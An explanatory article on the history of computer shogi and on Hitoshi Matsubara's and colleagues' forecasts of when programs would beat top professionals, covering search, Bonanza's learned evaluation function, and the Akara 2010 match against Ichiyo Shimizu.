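# Hitoshi Matsubara's forecasts of when computers would beat top shogi professionals

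## What a program had to beat, and what would count as beating it

Shogi, or Japanese chess, is a board game in which two players each try to trap the other's king. Hitoshi Matsubara is a Japanese AI researcher who has promoted the development of shogi programs since the 1990s. On several occasions he and his colleagues forecast when programs would play as well as professionals, and then as well as the best professionals. In 2017 the program Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. Even with that result, how good the forecasts were depends on what counts as beating the professionals. It can mean anything from one win over one professional to lasting superiority over all of them, and years separate the two.

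### Matsubara and the shogi programmers

Matsubara first tried to write a shogi program in 1977, when he was a student who had just encountered his first computer, according to his *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional Players versus Computer Shogi"). In *人生はゲームだ（前編）* ("Life Is a Game, Part One"), Matsubara (2023) recalls that shogi was too hard for a beginner teaching himself Fortran, and that he finished a program that solved shogi checkmate problems only later, after more training.

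Research on games was not respected in Japan at the time. Matsubara earned his doctorate for work on image recognition and robots, joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a national research institute, and hid his shogi work until he was past thirty. When he tried to buy shogi books with his research budget, an administrator phoned to question him and made him justify the purchase in writing. Attitudes changed in the 1990s, as the generation that disliked games began to retire. By then Matsubara had moved from programming to promotion, and by his own account he wrote hardly any papers on shogi.

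He is also a strong amateur player, ranked 5-dan. From about 2005 he seldom beat the programs, although he knew how they worked and thought this made him much harder for a computer to beat than other players of his grade. He also had a stake in the outcome, because from 2008 he was vice-chairman of the committee that the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ), the country's main learned society for computing, set up to defeat a top professional.

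Matsubara is now president of the Computer Shogi Association (CSA), founded by Takenobu Takizawa and Yoshiyuki Kotani, two early writers of shogi programs. Takizawa's *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* gives the founding year as 1986, but his *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史* ("History of the World Computer Shogi Championship", 2021) dates a forerunner group to 1986 and the association itself to 1987. Takizawa says his research group wrote the first shogi program in November 1974, while Matsubara dates the start of computer shogi to 1975. The CSA held its first championship for programs in December 1990, with six entrants. There were 43 entrants in 2004 and 55 at the 36th championship in May 2026, according to Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*.

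### Why shogi is harder for a computer than chess

In shogi, unlike in chess, players keep the pieces they capture. On a later turn, instead of moving a piece, a player may "drop" a captured one on an empty square as his or her own. There are few limits on drops. A player may not drop a pawn on a file where he or she already has one, or give checkmate by dropping a pawn, but dropping any other piece may give check or mate at once.

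Takizawa gives an average of about 80 legal moves in a shogi position, against 35 in chess. The gap widens as the game goes on, since both sides gather pieces in hand, and an endgame position can easily have more than 200 legal moves. The average depends on which games one samples. *SUPER-SOMA*, a paper on judging exchanges of pieces in shogi, reports a mean of 106, a median of 90 and a maximum of 340. But its sample was 100 games between two programs, all lasting at least 300 moves, which is very long for shogi, so 80 is probably more accurate for ordinary play.

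The number of possible lines of play multiplies with each further move a program looks ahead, counting one turn by one player as a move. Four moves ahead, there are about 1.5 million lines with 35 choices per turn and about 41 million with 80.

Matsubara estimates that a whole game can be played in 10¹²⁰ ways in chess and 10²²⁰ in shogi. Shogi's total is larger because its games are longer and offer more choices per move. With 80 options at each of about 115 moves, the total is roughly 10²¹⁹, while 35 options at each of 80 moves give about 10¹²⁴. In the lecture slides *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How Will Artificial Intelligence Change the World?"), Matsubara (2015) gives a figure of 10³⁶⁰ for the board game Go, which places shogi between chess and Go. *Natural Developments in Game Research*, a comparison of shogi with chess, treats this complexity as the most important difference between the two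 games. It recommends shogi as the next research target on the grounds that chess would soon stop being a contest and Go was still too risky.

These numbers support the claim that computers would beat the best players at shogi later than at chess, but they give little indication of how much later. No program plays through all 10²²⁰ possible games of shogi, or all 10¹²⁰ of chess, so its strength depends on how well it uses the tiny share it can examine.

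### How a program chooses a move

A shogi program has two main parts. The search runs through possible moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on, as far as time allows. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line of play, giving higher scores to positions that seem better for the program. The program then chooses the move that leads to the highest score if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program.

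In *最近のコンピュータ将棋の技術背景とGPS将棋* ("The Technical Background of Recent Computer Shogi, and GPS Shogi"), Kaneko (2009) offers a deliberately crude evaluation function that gives a side 100 points for each pawn it owns and 400 for each other piece. A program comparing two moves while it still has its full set of nine pawns and eleven other pieces would have 5,300 points.

| Move | Score after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
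|---|---|---|
| A: the rook takes a pawn | 5,400 | 5,000 (the opponent takes the rook) |
| B: a pawn advances | 5,300 | 5,200 (the opponent takes the pawn) |

The program chooses A if it stops searching after its own move. If it searches one move further, it finds that A loses a rook for a pawn, and it chooses B. A perfect evaluation function would make deeper search unnecessary, because the score after one move would already be right. Real evaluation functions make mistakes, and deeper search catches some of them, though Kaneko notes that each extra move of depth brings a smaller gain than the one before.

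Counting pieces is also a poor guide in shogi because material can matter much less late in the game. Captured pieces return to play, so almost every game ends in checkmate, and the endgame is usually a race between two attacks. Losing a rook early often loses the game, but in the endgame the same loss may not matter at all if the player's own attack arrives first. A program therefore has to change the weight of each feature as the game proceeds. GPS Shogi, the University of Tokyo program that Kaneko helped to write, blended separate evaluation functions for the opening, middle game and endgame according to how far the game had gone. Programmers long set such weights by hand, until machine learning from professionals' games automated much of the work.

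This matters for forecasting because computing speed grows fairly regularly and forecasters can extrapolate it, while the ideas that improve a program's judgement of positions come at unpredictable times. The whole field had become clearly stronger by the 2009 championship, and Kaneko credited mostly software, because the entrants' machines had changed little in a year.

### Grades, titles and three thresholds

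Shogi players hold grades called dan, with higher numbers for stronger players. Amateurs and professionals have separate scales, so it is easy to misjudge how close a program had come to beating professionals.

A regular professional starts at 4-dan. To get there, a young player has to enter the Shoreikai, the training school of the Japan Shogi Association (the professionals' organisation), and climb through the kyu grades, which count down to 1-kyu, and then from 1-dan to 3-dan. Kids Web Japan's *The Girl Who Hopes to Become a Professional Shogi Player* (2004) describes a new entrant, Sae Ito, aged eleven, whose apprentice grade of 6-kyu was about equal to 4-dan for an adult amateur. She needed nine promotions to reach professional 4-dan, and the last went only to the two players with the best records in each six-month league.

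In 2004 the professional Kiyokazu Katsumata judged the best programs to be about amateur 5-dan, which is far weaker than his own grade, professional 5-dan. When YSS, that year's champion program, played him after the tournament, he gave it a rook handicap, starting without one of his two strongest pieces. YSS won, and according to Takizawa, almost nobody had imagined that a program could beat a professional even with that handicap.

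Women's professionals are a separate category and compete against one another. Kids Web Japan counted 50 of them in 2004. Eleven had entered the Shoreikai, but none had risen above 1-dan there, and no woman had yet become a regular professional. A win over a women's professional could therefore truthfully be called a win over a professional, even if the program was still much weaker than the regular professionals.

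Titles rank above grades in professional shogi, and the two highest are Meijin and Ryuo. Meijin, the oldest, was hereditary from the early seventeenth century until 1937 and has been won in competition since. Ryuo dates only from 1988 but carries the most prize money.

Forecasts about shogi programs tend to run three thresholds together:

- **Beating some professional.** Any one will do, which makes this the easiest to pass, and easier still if women's professionals count.
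- **Beating a top professional.** Matsubara (2015), in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project"), concedes that the term has no clear definition. He takes it to mean a strong player who has held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryuo, for some years or more.
- **Beating the reigning Meijin.** Only one person at a time fits this description.

A player who has just won the Meijin title for the first time does not meet Matsubara's definition of a top professional, and a top professional with many titles may not be the current Meijin. This distinction hardly seemed to matter when the IPSJ committee drew up its plans. The committee meant to play a women's professional, then a male professional, then a top professional, and it hoped the last would be Yoshiharu Habu, who was also Meijin.

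### A match or an estimate

Even with a fixed threshold, people can decide whether a program has passed it either by holding a public match or by estimating from other evidence whether the program would win more games than it lost.

Kaneko expected that most people would accept a program's strength once they read that it had beaten a professional. But a single loss could not show whether the program would lose all of a hundred games or win occasionally, and a single win is also weak evidence. A program that would win only 30 of 100 games against an opponent has a 30 per cent chance of winning a one-game match, and one that would win 60 has a 40 per cent chance of losing it. It takes about a hundred games to distinguish a 60 per cent win rate from an even contest with reasonable confidence. Games against professionals were scarce, and from 2005 the Japan Shogi Association forbade its members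 to play computers in public without permission.

So a match can come too early, with the weaker side winning it. Matsubara thinks this happened in chess. He writes that Garry Kasparov was probably still the better player when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and that Kasparov lost the last game because of pressure.

An estimate concerns strength itself. When Matsubara wrote in 2015 that programs had "caught up" with top professionals, he meant that they would probably win more games than they lost over many games, not that they would win every time. The evidence for such an estimate is limited. Games between programs are plentiful, and Floodgate, an internet server that pairs programs every half hour, ran 50,620 in 2008. But these games rank programs only against each other, and a program that does well against one opponent may do worse against the next. Takizawa regretted that programs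 had no tradition of playing people under tournament conditions, which left their real strength unclear. Online games against people help somewhat, but people choose whether to play a program. Kaneko points to computer Go, where some players avoided programs and others played almost nothing else. Another approach is to have a program score the moves in recorded games, both human and computer, and compare how much each player's moves worsen their position. All these methods infer how a program would do against the best humans from other evidence, so an error in the inference changes the estimated date when programs caught up.

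The larger source of disagreement is probably that players can decline a match and sponsors can withdraw while the programs go on improving, so the match may come years after a fair estimate would have put the program ahead. Matsubara's slides of May 2015 give the example of Othello, where the top human didn't play a program until 1997, too late for a close match, and lost overwhelmingly. He feared that shogi was also missing the chance for a close match. He said that programs playing at full strength could already outscore Habu, yet no top professional had faced one since the IPSJ project began. He thought it possible that computers would pass the best humans without ever playing them.

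## What was predicted, when and on what grounds

The earliest forecast of how long computers would need to play shogi well dates from 1974, and the last before Ponanza beat the Meijin dates from 2015. The forecasts cover levels of play from club amateur to the best player alive. Matsubara's own dated forecasts begin in 2007.

| Made in | By | Level of play | Year named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Unnamed, reported by Takizawa | Amateur 1-dan | About 2024 |
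| 1996 | Yoshiharu Habu | Beating Habu | 2015 |
| Late 2007 | Matsubara and two colleagues | Beating a top professional | 2010 |
| Spring 2010 | Matsubara | Playing and beating a top professional | "A few years" later |
| About 2011 | Matsubara | Able to beat a top professional | 2015 at the latest |
| May 2015 | Matsubara | Out of reach of every human | 2020 or 2021 |

### The fifty-year estimate

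When Takizawa's group began its first program in 1974, shogi seemed so complex that people expected programs to need about 50 years to reach amateur 1-dan. Takizawa, who recorded this estimate thirty years later, does not say who made it or how.

Progress was slow at first. In 1984 Takizawa's program played the national primary-school champion, Yoshiyuki Kubota, and earned a grade of 5-kyu, five steps below 1-dan. But by 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and computer scientist, judged the best programs to be strong 1-dans. They had taken about 21 years, less than half the time estimated in 1974. Takizawa gives much of the credit to the CSA, which nobody could have factored into that estimate. It ran the championships, and its members published their methods.

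### Chess as a precedent

In June 1996 Matsubara, Iida and Reijer Grimbergen, a Dutch shogi programmer, predicted in *Natural Developments in Game Research* that chess would stop being competitively interesting "in the near future". They expected the same of Chinese chess, because it is about as complex as chess and the same techniques would work. They preferred shogi to Go as the next target because they believed that understanding how people think when they play was essential to finding new techniques, and researchers knew little about this for Go. The paper's abstract gives no year for shogi.

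The prediction about chess came true within a year. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue earlier in 1996, by three wins to one with two draws. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by two wins to one with three draws.

Earlier forecasts about chess were much worse. In the 1950s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, and in the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that none ever would. Matsubara lists both in his 2015 slides and calls Simon's forecast a tall story.

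One way to forecast shogi was to assume that its programs would take as long to develop as chess programs had. Takizawa notes that Deep Blue won 48 years after the first paper on computer chess. Work on shogi programs began in 1974, so an equal interval would end in 2022. Matsubara's slides also allow a comparison by playing strength. They date the first chess program of about amateur 1-dan strength to 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue's victory. Shogi programs reached amateur 1-dan in 1995, so the same interval would end in 2025.

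A comparison based on computing power gives an even later date. In The Seattle Times' *Computers Are Still No Match For Japan's Shogi Masters* (1999), the programmer Kazuro Morita said that a good shogi program would have to read at least 20 moves ahead, compared with 14 for Deep Blue. The standard search method skips replies that cannot change its choice, which at best cuts the number of positions to about the square root of the total. For 14 moves of chess, with 35 choices at each, that leaves 35⁷, or about 64 billion positions. Deep Blue could come close to this, since at 200 million positions a second it could search 36 billion in three minutes. For 20 moves of shogi, with 80 choices at each, the same method leaves 80¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹ positions, more than 100 million times as many. If computing speed doubled every eighteen months, a machine that could search them all in three minutes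 would arrive in the late 2030s.

All three comparisons are crude, and they leave out the fact that shogi programmers, starting later, could borrow methods that chess programmers had taken decades to develop. But Matsubara wrote that these methods would not beat the Meijin if programmers simply carried them over to shogi. Anyone who expected success by 2010 or 2015 therefore had to expect better software as well as faster machines.

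### Habu's answer, and what Takizawa made of it

Also in 1996, someone asked Habu when a computer would beat him, and he answered "2015". Takizawa does not report why Habu chose that year, but counts him among the few professionals who recognised how much the programs had improved. The answer was still bold, because the best programs were then at about amateur 1-dan and Habu held all seven major titles for part of that year.

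In September 1998, the IPSJ's magazine published *Computer Shogi Will Come of Age*, whose Japanese title means "Can a Computer Beat the Shogi Meijin?" Matsubara had published a book on shogi and computers in 1994 and edited a series on the progress of computer shogi from 1996, but no known forecast of his from the 1990s names a year for shogi.

After the 2004 championship, Takizawa thought that a good program would beat a professional "in the near future", and that Habu's date of 2015 sounded reasonable for beating Habu himself. The best programs still had far to go. In 2003 the champion program, IS Shogi, beat Katsumata when he played without his rook and bishop, and in 2004 YSS beat him when he played without only his rook. According to Takizawa, student champions used to win about a third of their games against professional champions at the rook handicap. If one game is any guide, the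 best program of 2004 was perhaps as good as a student champion.

Takizawa had two reservations about 2015. He expected Habu, who would be only 45 by then, to still be at his peak. He also thought that beating Habu might take special-purpose hardware like Deep Blue's chess chips. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team had shown interest in designing a shogi chip, but nothing concrete had followed.

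The alternative to special hardware was to search more selectively, and several programs already did. Gekisashi, the 2002 champion, used professionals' games to estimate how likely a player was to choose each type of move. For example, it gave moving a rook out of an attack a probability of 0.7. The program multiplied these probabilities along each line of play and stopped when the product fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a line of moves that each have a probability of 0.8 runs to 20 moves, while a line of moves with a probability of 0.1 ends after two. Such a program can reach Morita's 20 moves on the most natural lines while examining far fewer than 10¹⁹ positions, but it may not search an unusual move deeply enough to find that it is the best one.

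### One dan every two years

Matsubara and Takizawa both describe the progress that followed as steady. Matsubara writes that programs became dan-level amateurs in the mid-1990s and then gained about one dan every two years. Starting from 1-dan in 1995, the grade in any later year is

grade = 1 + (year − 1995) ÷ 2

This gives 5-dan in 2003 and 5.5 in 2004, the year in which Katsumata judged the best programs to be about 5-dan.

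The fit is looser than it looks, because Takizawa gives two dates for when computers reached 5-dan in the same 2010 article, 2003 in a chronology and about 2005 in the text. If 2005 is right, each dan took two and a half years. Both men also stated the rate in hindsight, in 2010 or later, so it describes past progress and was not a forecast made at the time.

The line also fits poorly when extended. It gives 7.5-dan for 2008, but Kunihito Hoki, who wrote the program Bonanza, still rated shogi programs at "strong amateur 5-dan" in his 2008 slides, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal Control of Game-Tree Search"). Takizawa, however, thought that progress had become very fast after 2005. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that amateur grades are a poor measure near the top. After the entry for 5-dan, Takizawa's chronology lists results against leading amateurs instead of grades.

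A larger problem is that the amateur scale does not show how strong professionals are. A new entrant to the Shoreikai starts at about amateur 4-dan, nine promotions short of professional. If each promotion is worth a full amateur dan, a new professional is at 13 on the amateur scale, which the line reaches in 2019. If each is worth half a dan, a new professional is at 8.5, which the line reaches in 2010. Top professionals are stronger still, by an amount that cannot be worked out from the rate.

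### The plan to win by 2010

In 2007 Matsubara was on the board of the IPSJ, and one of its main tasks was to plan an event for the society's fiftieth anniversary in 2010. After a meeting late in 2007, he went drinking with the society's secretary-general and its vice-president, Hideyuki Nakashima, who was also president of Matsubara's university. They decided that a program might be able to beat a top professional by 2010 if the shogi programmers pooled their efforts and the society supplied fast computers. Matsubara admits that drinking contributed to the idea, but they still liked it when sober, and the board adopted it in early 2008.

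The committee scheduled the match with a women's professional for early 2009, the one with a male professional for autumn 2009 and the hoped-for match with Habu for 2010. Each depended on the computer winning the one before.

The choice of opponent mattered because of precedents in other games. Takeshi Ito (2010), a cognitive scientist on the project, took up Matsubara's discussion of these precedents in *編集にあたって* ("From the Editor"). He wrote that a checkers program could not claim to have beaten the best human player until it had beaten the champion Marion Tinsley.

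The plan had real evidence behind it. Programs were by then about level with the best amateurs, and in March 2007 Bonanza had played well before losing to Akira Watanabe, the Ryuo titleholder. But the year 2010 came from the society's anniversary, and Matsubara's account gives no calculation for it. The history of computer chess gave little support for such a short schedule. By his own dates, chess programs reached professional level in the 1980s and beat the world champion in 1997, at least seven years later. The committee allowed less than two years between its first match against a women's professional and a match against Habu.

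Some specialists did expect progress to speed up. Kaneko predicted in September 2009 that programs would improve faster than before, because more of them could now compete at the top. Iida was bolder, describing shogi programs as closing in on the Meijin in a 2008 lecture abstract, *コンピュータ囲碁とゲーム情報学* ("Computer Go and Game Informatics"). In April 2010 he wrote in *名人を超えるコンピュータ将棋* ("A Computer Challenging Human Champion in Shogi"), the final report on a research grant, that a computer could possibly beat the Meijin in fast games and that his own program, TACOS, had reached the Meijin's level. The claim about TACOS is hard to believe, since it had not finished in the top three of any world championship from 2005 to 2009.

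The timetable failed for lack of money. The expected sponsor withdrew, the financial crisis of autumn 2008 deterred other sponsors, and no match took place in 2009. That December Nakashima and Kunio Yonenaga, the president of the Japan Shogi Association, agreed to hold the first match in autumn 2010 with or without a sponsor.

Matsubara revised his forecast accordingly. In May 2010 he wrote that a win over the women's professional Ichiyo Shimizu would lead to a match with a male professional, while a loss would send the program back to playing amateurs. He now expected to face a top professional "a few years" later, and to win. Nakashima reported in the same issue that the Shogi Association thought it would be about five years before the Meijin had to play a computer, which would mean about 2015. He found this too relaxed, because programs were already passing the top amateurs and he worried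 that they would soon be too strong for a worthwhile match.

### The odds before the match with Shimizu

As the October 2010 match approached, Matsubara told reporters that the computer had a 95 per cent chance of winning. He later explained that he meant the program would certainly win, but that a researcher cannot say 100. Privately he put the chance at about 75 per cent, or three wins in four games, but he thought that the man responsible for the computer's side should sound confident.

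With a 95 per cent chance of winning, the program would lose about one game in 20, and with a 75 per cent chance it would lose about five. The program won, but a win was likely under both figures, so a single game could hardly show which was better.

This is the only forecast for which Matsubara has given both a public and a private number. The difference between the two is a reason to treat his other public statements from this period with some caution, since he was promoting the project at the time, though he may not have exaggerated all of them as much.

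Takizawa, then president of the CSA, also expected the computer to win, but his forecast depended on Shimizu's preparation. He wrote in May 2010 that she would probably have been the favourite against a program of 2005 strength. He thought a current program would have a considerable advantage if she had no experience of playing programs, so he wanted her to practise against them and to hear in detail how they worked. He was now worried about the human player, whereas in 2005 he had worried that Gekisashi would be crushed when it entered a national amateur tournament.

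### "By 2015 at the latest"

Matsubara made his clearest forecast after the win over Shimizu, in an account written around the start of 2011 or later. He expected computers to be able to challenge and beat a top professional by 2015 at the latest. He called the day this would happen "X-day".

The forecast's wording sets a deadline, so programs would have fulfilled it by reaching the predicted strength in either 2012 or 2015. It concerns how strong programs would be, and Matsubara did not promise that a top professional would have played and lost to one by the deadline. He hoped for more matches soon but expected trouble finding sponsors.

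He gave no calculation for 2015 either. The evidence in the same account is the steady gain of one dan every two years, the good fight against Watanabe, the even results against champion amateurs and the defeat of Shimizu. This showed that programs were near professional level, but it gave much weaker grounds for estimating how long they would take to reach the top. Habu had named the same year in 1996, when there was far less evidence, and the deadline was also close to the Shogi Association's five years, but Matsubara mentions neither.

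### The forecasts of May 2015

In his lecture slides of 31 May 2015, Matsubara claimed that a program could already outscore Habu. He predicted that in five or six years no human would be able to win at all. He also predicted that if a top professional first played a program on fair terms in four or five years' time, the result would be a "tragedy of shogi", a contest as one-sided as the Othello match of 1997. Six months after the lecture, he declared the IPSJ's project complete.

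Matsubara was therefore predicting that the human share of wins would fall from less than half to almost nothing by 2020 or 2021. Chess was a precedent. After 1997 the advantage had passed from a supercomputer to ordinary personal computers, and he noted that by 2015 smartphones were beginning to overtake the world champion. He also expected shogi programs to keep improving without stronger humans to learn from, because programmers had started to train them on games between programs.

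He was less sure that the decisive match would ever take place. He called avoiding it the "pass-by strategy" and thought other fields might adopt it too.

The slides are inconsistent about how strong the programs had become. One describes a computer as the world's strongest shogi player. Another, which compares several games, lists computers as the winners at checkers, Othello and chess but rates them only "equivalent to professionals" at shogi. Other specialists' assessments were a little more cautious than Matsubara's boldest claim. In October 2015 *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* rated the best programs as equal to the best human players.

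## Bonanza and Akara: the record from 2005 to 2010

In 2005 the best shogi programs still played at the level of very strong amateurs. Gekisashi won all seven of its games in the final of that year's computer championship and then beat the professional Kiyokazu Katsumata, who started without his bishop. Takizawa writes that the result surprised spectators because top amateurs had until recently won only about a third of their games against top professionals at that handicap.

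In June the Yomiuri newspaper let Gekisashi enter the national Amateur Ryuo championship, where it faced the representatives of Japan's prefectures. It won its first three games and lost the fourth, finishing in the top 16 of 56 entrants. Akira Watanabe, the professional Ryuo titleholder, rated the program amateur 6-dan or better. Another professional, Hideyuki Takano, thought it was as strong as a prefectural representative and said the opening was the greatest weakness of shogi programs.

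On 18 September, TACOS, a program from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), became the first to play a professional in public without a handicap. According to JAIST (2005), it was ahead of Takanori Hashimoto, a 5-dan, until about move 80, and many in the audience expected it to win. Then Hashimoto found a remarkable defence, TACOS began to play strange moves, and Hashimoto won.

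TechWave (2010), a news site, dates the Japan Shogi Association's ban on unauthorised public games to the following month. Matsubara supposes the association had noticed how close the contests were becoming. Between the ban and the end of 2010, only Watanabe and Ichiyo Shimizu played programs in public on even terms, so the record for these years is mainly games between programs and games against amateurs.

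### Bonanza's search

Kunihito Hoki wrote Bonanza in his spare time while working as a chemist at the University of Toronto. He knew little about shogi and, according to Takizawa, relied on papers about chess programs without reading those about shogi programs. He released Bonanza free of charge in June 2005.

He adopted chess's full-width search, which considers every legal move instead of a few plausible ones. Matsubara explains that the earliest chess programs had imitated people by looking only at a handful of promising moves. Their programmers could not give them enough chess knowledge to choose those moves well, so the programs often left out the right one. Chess programs improved steadily once programmers gave up this imitation in the 1970s.

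Full-width search is slow in shogi because each extra move of depth multiplies the thinking time by about nine, even if the program skips replies that cannot change its choice. Hoki added two more shortcuts from chess. One abandons a line if a side would still be far ahead after passing its turn. The other skips moves that could not gain enough to matter when the search is near the end of a line. With these shortcuts, each extra move multiplied Bonanza's thinking time by about three in the opening and five in the endgame. Takizawa points out that they can occasionally change the result, so the search was not strictly full-width.

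Hoki tried Bonanza on a position from research by Takeshi Ito, Matsubara and Reijer Grimbergen into how professionals think. The professionals had concentrated on three moves. Bonanza searched about 100 million positions, more than 60 per cent of them arising from other moves, but it chose one of the three.

### How Bonanza learned its weights

Bonanza's second innovation was that Hoki set the weights in its evaluation function automatically, from records of games. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, contrasts this with Deep Blue, whose 8,150 weights the IBM team had adjusted by hand. Bonanza had about 10,000 weights when it first competed and some 50 million in later versions. Other shogi programmers had started to use machine learning in 2003 and 2004, but mostly for parts of the evaluation. In the abstract of his original paper, Hoki described his method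 as, to his knowledge, the first practical way to learn an evaluation function automatically for chess or any related game.

The method assumes that a program plays better the more often it agrees with experts. It takes a position from an expert's game and compares the move the expert chose with every other legal move. If the program scores another move higher, the weights are probably wrong, and the method records a penalty. It then looks for the weights that make the total penalty as small as possible. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, write the main part of this total as

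J(P, w) = Σₚ Σₘ T( s(p.d, w) − s(p.m, w) ), where T(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ax))

- **P** is the set of training positions, and **p** is one of them.
- **w** is the list of weights in the evaluation function.
- **d** is the move the expert chose in p, and **m** is any other legal move there. The sums run over every position and every such m.
- **s(p.d, w)** is the score that the program's search gives the position after the expert's move, from the point of view of the player making it, and **s(p.m, w)** is the score after m.
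- **T** converts the difference between the two scores into a penalty between 0 and 1, and the constant **a** sets how sharply the penalty changes.

Suppose a position has just two candidate moves. The expert's move puts a gold (a piece that usually defends the king) beside the king, and the alternative wins a pawn worth 100 points. At first the program gives a gold beside the king a weight of 0, so it scores the expert's move at 0 and the alternative at 100. With Hoki and Kaneko's value of 0.0273 for a, raising that weight changes the penalty as follows.

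| Weight for the gold | Expert's move | Winning the pawn | Difference x | Penalty T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 120 | 100 | +20 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | +100 | 0.06 |

The program rates the expert's move higher once the weight exceeds 100. In real training, the same weight affects millions of other comparisons, including some in which the expert rejected a move that put a gold beside the king, so the method settles on the value that fits them best overall. To find that value, it checks whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce J, changes the weight by a small fixed step, and repeats.

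T falls gradually from 1 to 0, so a small change in a weight changes J and shows whether to raise or lower that weight. If T dropped straight from 1 to 0, J would only count the moves that the program scored at least as high as the expert's, and a small change in a weight would usually leave that count unchanged. T also flattens out at both ends, so J changes little when an expert's move that already looks good is scored slightly higher. The same is true of an expert's move that looks terrible because the search is too shallow to find the point of it.

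Two further terms constrain the weights. One fixes the sum of the piece values, because doubling every weight would change J without changing any moves. The other penalises large weights, which matters most for features that rarely occur. Even so, Hoki found that for one unusual king position, Bonanza's score for an enemy rook varied between −400 and +350 from square to square, because the games contained too few examples.

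The early version learned from about 30,000 professional games and 30,000 games from an internet server. The latter were chosen mainly because they included kings that had advanced into enemy territory. Igami reports that Hoki later dropped the amateurs' internet games because they made Bonanza weaker.

### The 2006 championship and the game with Watanabe

Bonanza won the world computer championship in May 2006 on its first entry, ahead of 42 other programs. It won six of its seven games in the final and lost to YSS. It was lucky to beat Gekisashi, which, according to Takizawa, had found a forced checkmate but lost after a bug made it play a wrong move. Without the bug, Bonanza would have finished half a point behind YSS and KCC Shogi. Bonanza then lost an exhibition game to the amateur champion Yukio Kato, and it came fourth in the following year's championship.

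The Shogi Association nevertheless let Watanabe play Bonanza at a Tokyo hotel on 21 March 2007. Each side had two hours and then one minute per move, with no handicap. Bonanza moved first and resigned after 112 moves, but the game stayed close long enough to surprise the spectators. According to Igami, Watanabe said afterwards that he regretted agreeing to play because he felt there had been a real chance of losing. Hoki said Bonanza had put up a good fight.

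The game earned Bonanza recognition as a 2-dan of the Shoreikai, the training school for professionals. That grade is two promotions below professional, and a player who held it would be expected to lose to the Ryuo titleholder.

### Akara's four votes

For the match with Shimizu in 2010, the IPSJ combined four programs that had each won the championship: Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS. It named the system Akara 2010, after a Buddhist term for 10²²⁴, which is close to the estimated number of possible shogi games. In its formal letter of challenge, the society claimed to have a program good enough to rank with the Meijin. The Shogi Association replied that it admired the society's insolence. Both letters were part of a publicity ceremony, and the claim about the Meijin was not a serious estimate.

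Programmers had already tried voting. Takizawa lists a game from March 2009 in which Gekisashi, Bonanza and two other programs chose moves by majority vote and lost to a leading student player. Two months later, Monju finished third in the championship by choosing moves through a vote among six copies of Bonanza with randomly altered weights. The original Bonanza finished fifth, although it beat Monju in their game. Some of the Akara developers doubted that voting would help until experiments showed that the combination was stronger than its members.

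Gekisashi, the 2010 champion, had three points and the other three programs had two each. Akara played the move with the most points. It therefore played Gekisashi's move if at least one other program chose it or if all four programs chose different moves. Two other programs that agreed on a move could outvote Gekisashi by four points to three if the remaining program chose a third move. The programs first voted after about two minutes. If they were not unanimous, they kept searching and voted again, for up to about eight minutes.

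Matsubara wanted to avoid a complaint from the Deep Blue match, in which Kasparov had received no information about the computer while IBM had all his games. His team explained Akara to Shimizu and gave her the four programs to practise against. In her match they would run on much faster machines, including a cluster of more than 100 computers, but she could learn how they played.

### The game with Shimizu

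The game took place at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010. Each side had three hours and then one minute per move, and Shimizu moved first. *清水女流王将 vs あから2010* ("Women's Osho Shimizu vs Akara 2010"; Tsuruoka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2011) shows that the votes decided two important moves.

At move 36 Shimizu was attacking Akara's bishop with a pawn. Gekisashi chose to retreat the bishop, which the professional commentators also considered the natural move. Bonanza chose to give it up for a gold. GPS Shogi and YSS chose to take the pawn with a knight, giving up the knight, and their combined four points beat Gekisashi's three and Bonanza's two. Shimizu soon spent 53 minutes on one move, which left her less than 40 minutes for the rest of the game.

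At move 66, three programs initially selected a move with Akara's bishop on the board, while Gekisashi selected a drop of the bishop in hand. Near the end of the extra thinking time, Bonanza switched to Gekisashi's choice, which then won by five points to four. Shimizu had not expected the move, and the developers said her reply was a mistake. Most of the programs soon evaluated Akara as more than 1,000 points ahead, or about ten pawns. Shimizu resigned after 86 moves.

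Professionals thought that the game had been even, or that Shimizu had been ahead, until Akara took a clear lead in the endgame. The four programs rated Akara ahead almost throughout, but their scores are not independent evidence, because the same evaluation functions had chosen Akara's moves. Either way, the time shortage contributed to Shimizu's defeat, and Matsubara acknowledges that she made her mistake with too little time to think.

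Many people complained that it was unfair to use over 100 computers against one woman. Matsubara replied that professionals were so strong that the computer needed all the power it could get. He had expected that objection, but not the complaint that four programs had played one person and that Shimizu should have had three colleagues to consult. He answered that software normally consists of several programs, and he thought the critics were treating each program as a separate person.

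Neither complaint matters much for the forecasts, which concerned what computers could do and set no limit on hardware. The human help that Akara received matters more. Members of the committee studied Shimizu's games and picked an opening that would lead to sharp fighting, which suited the programs better than slow manoeuvring. Akara took its moves from a small handmade database until move 12. Matsubara conceded that a computer should ideally choose its own strategy, but said that the technology was not yet good enough.

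### Did learning speed up progress?

Results against leading amateurs support Takizawa's view that progress became much faster after 2005, although the change came later than Bonanza's debut. Programs lost all six of their games against Kato and Toru Shimizugami, another national champion, from 2005 to 2007, but won three out of four in 2008.

Expert estimates moved in the same direction. In his assessment of the 2007 championship, Takizawa said that a program of professional strength might appear within ten years. Two years later he judged that the best programs were reaching the level of average professionals.

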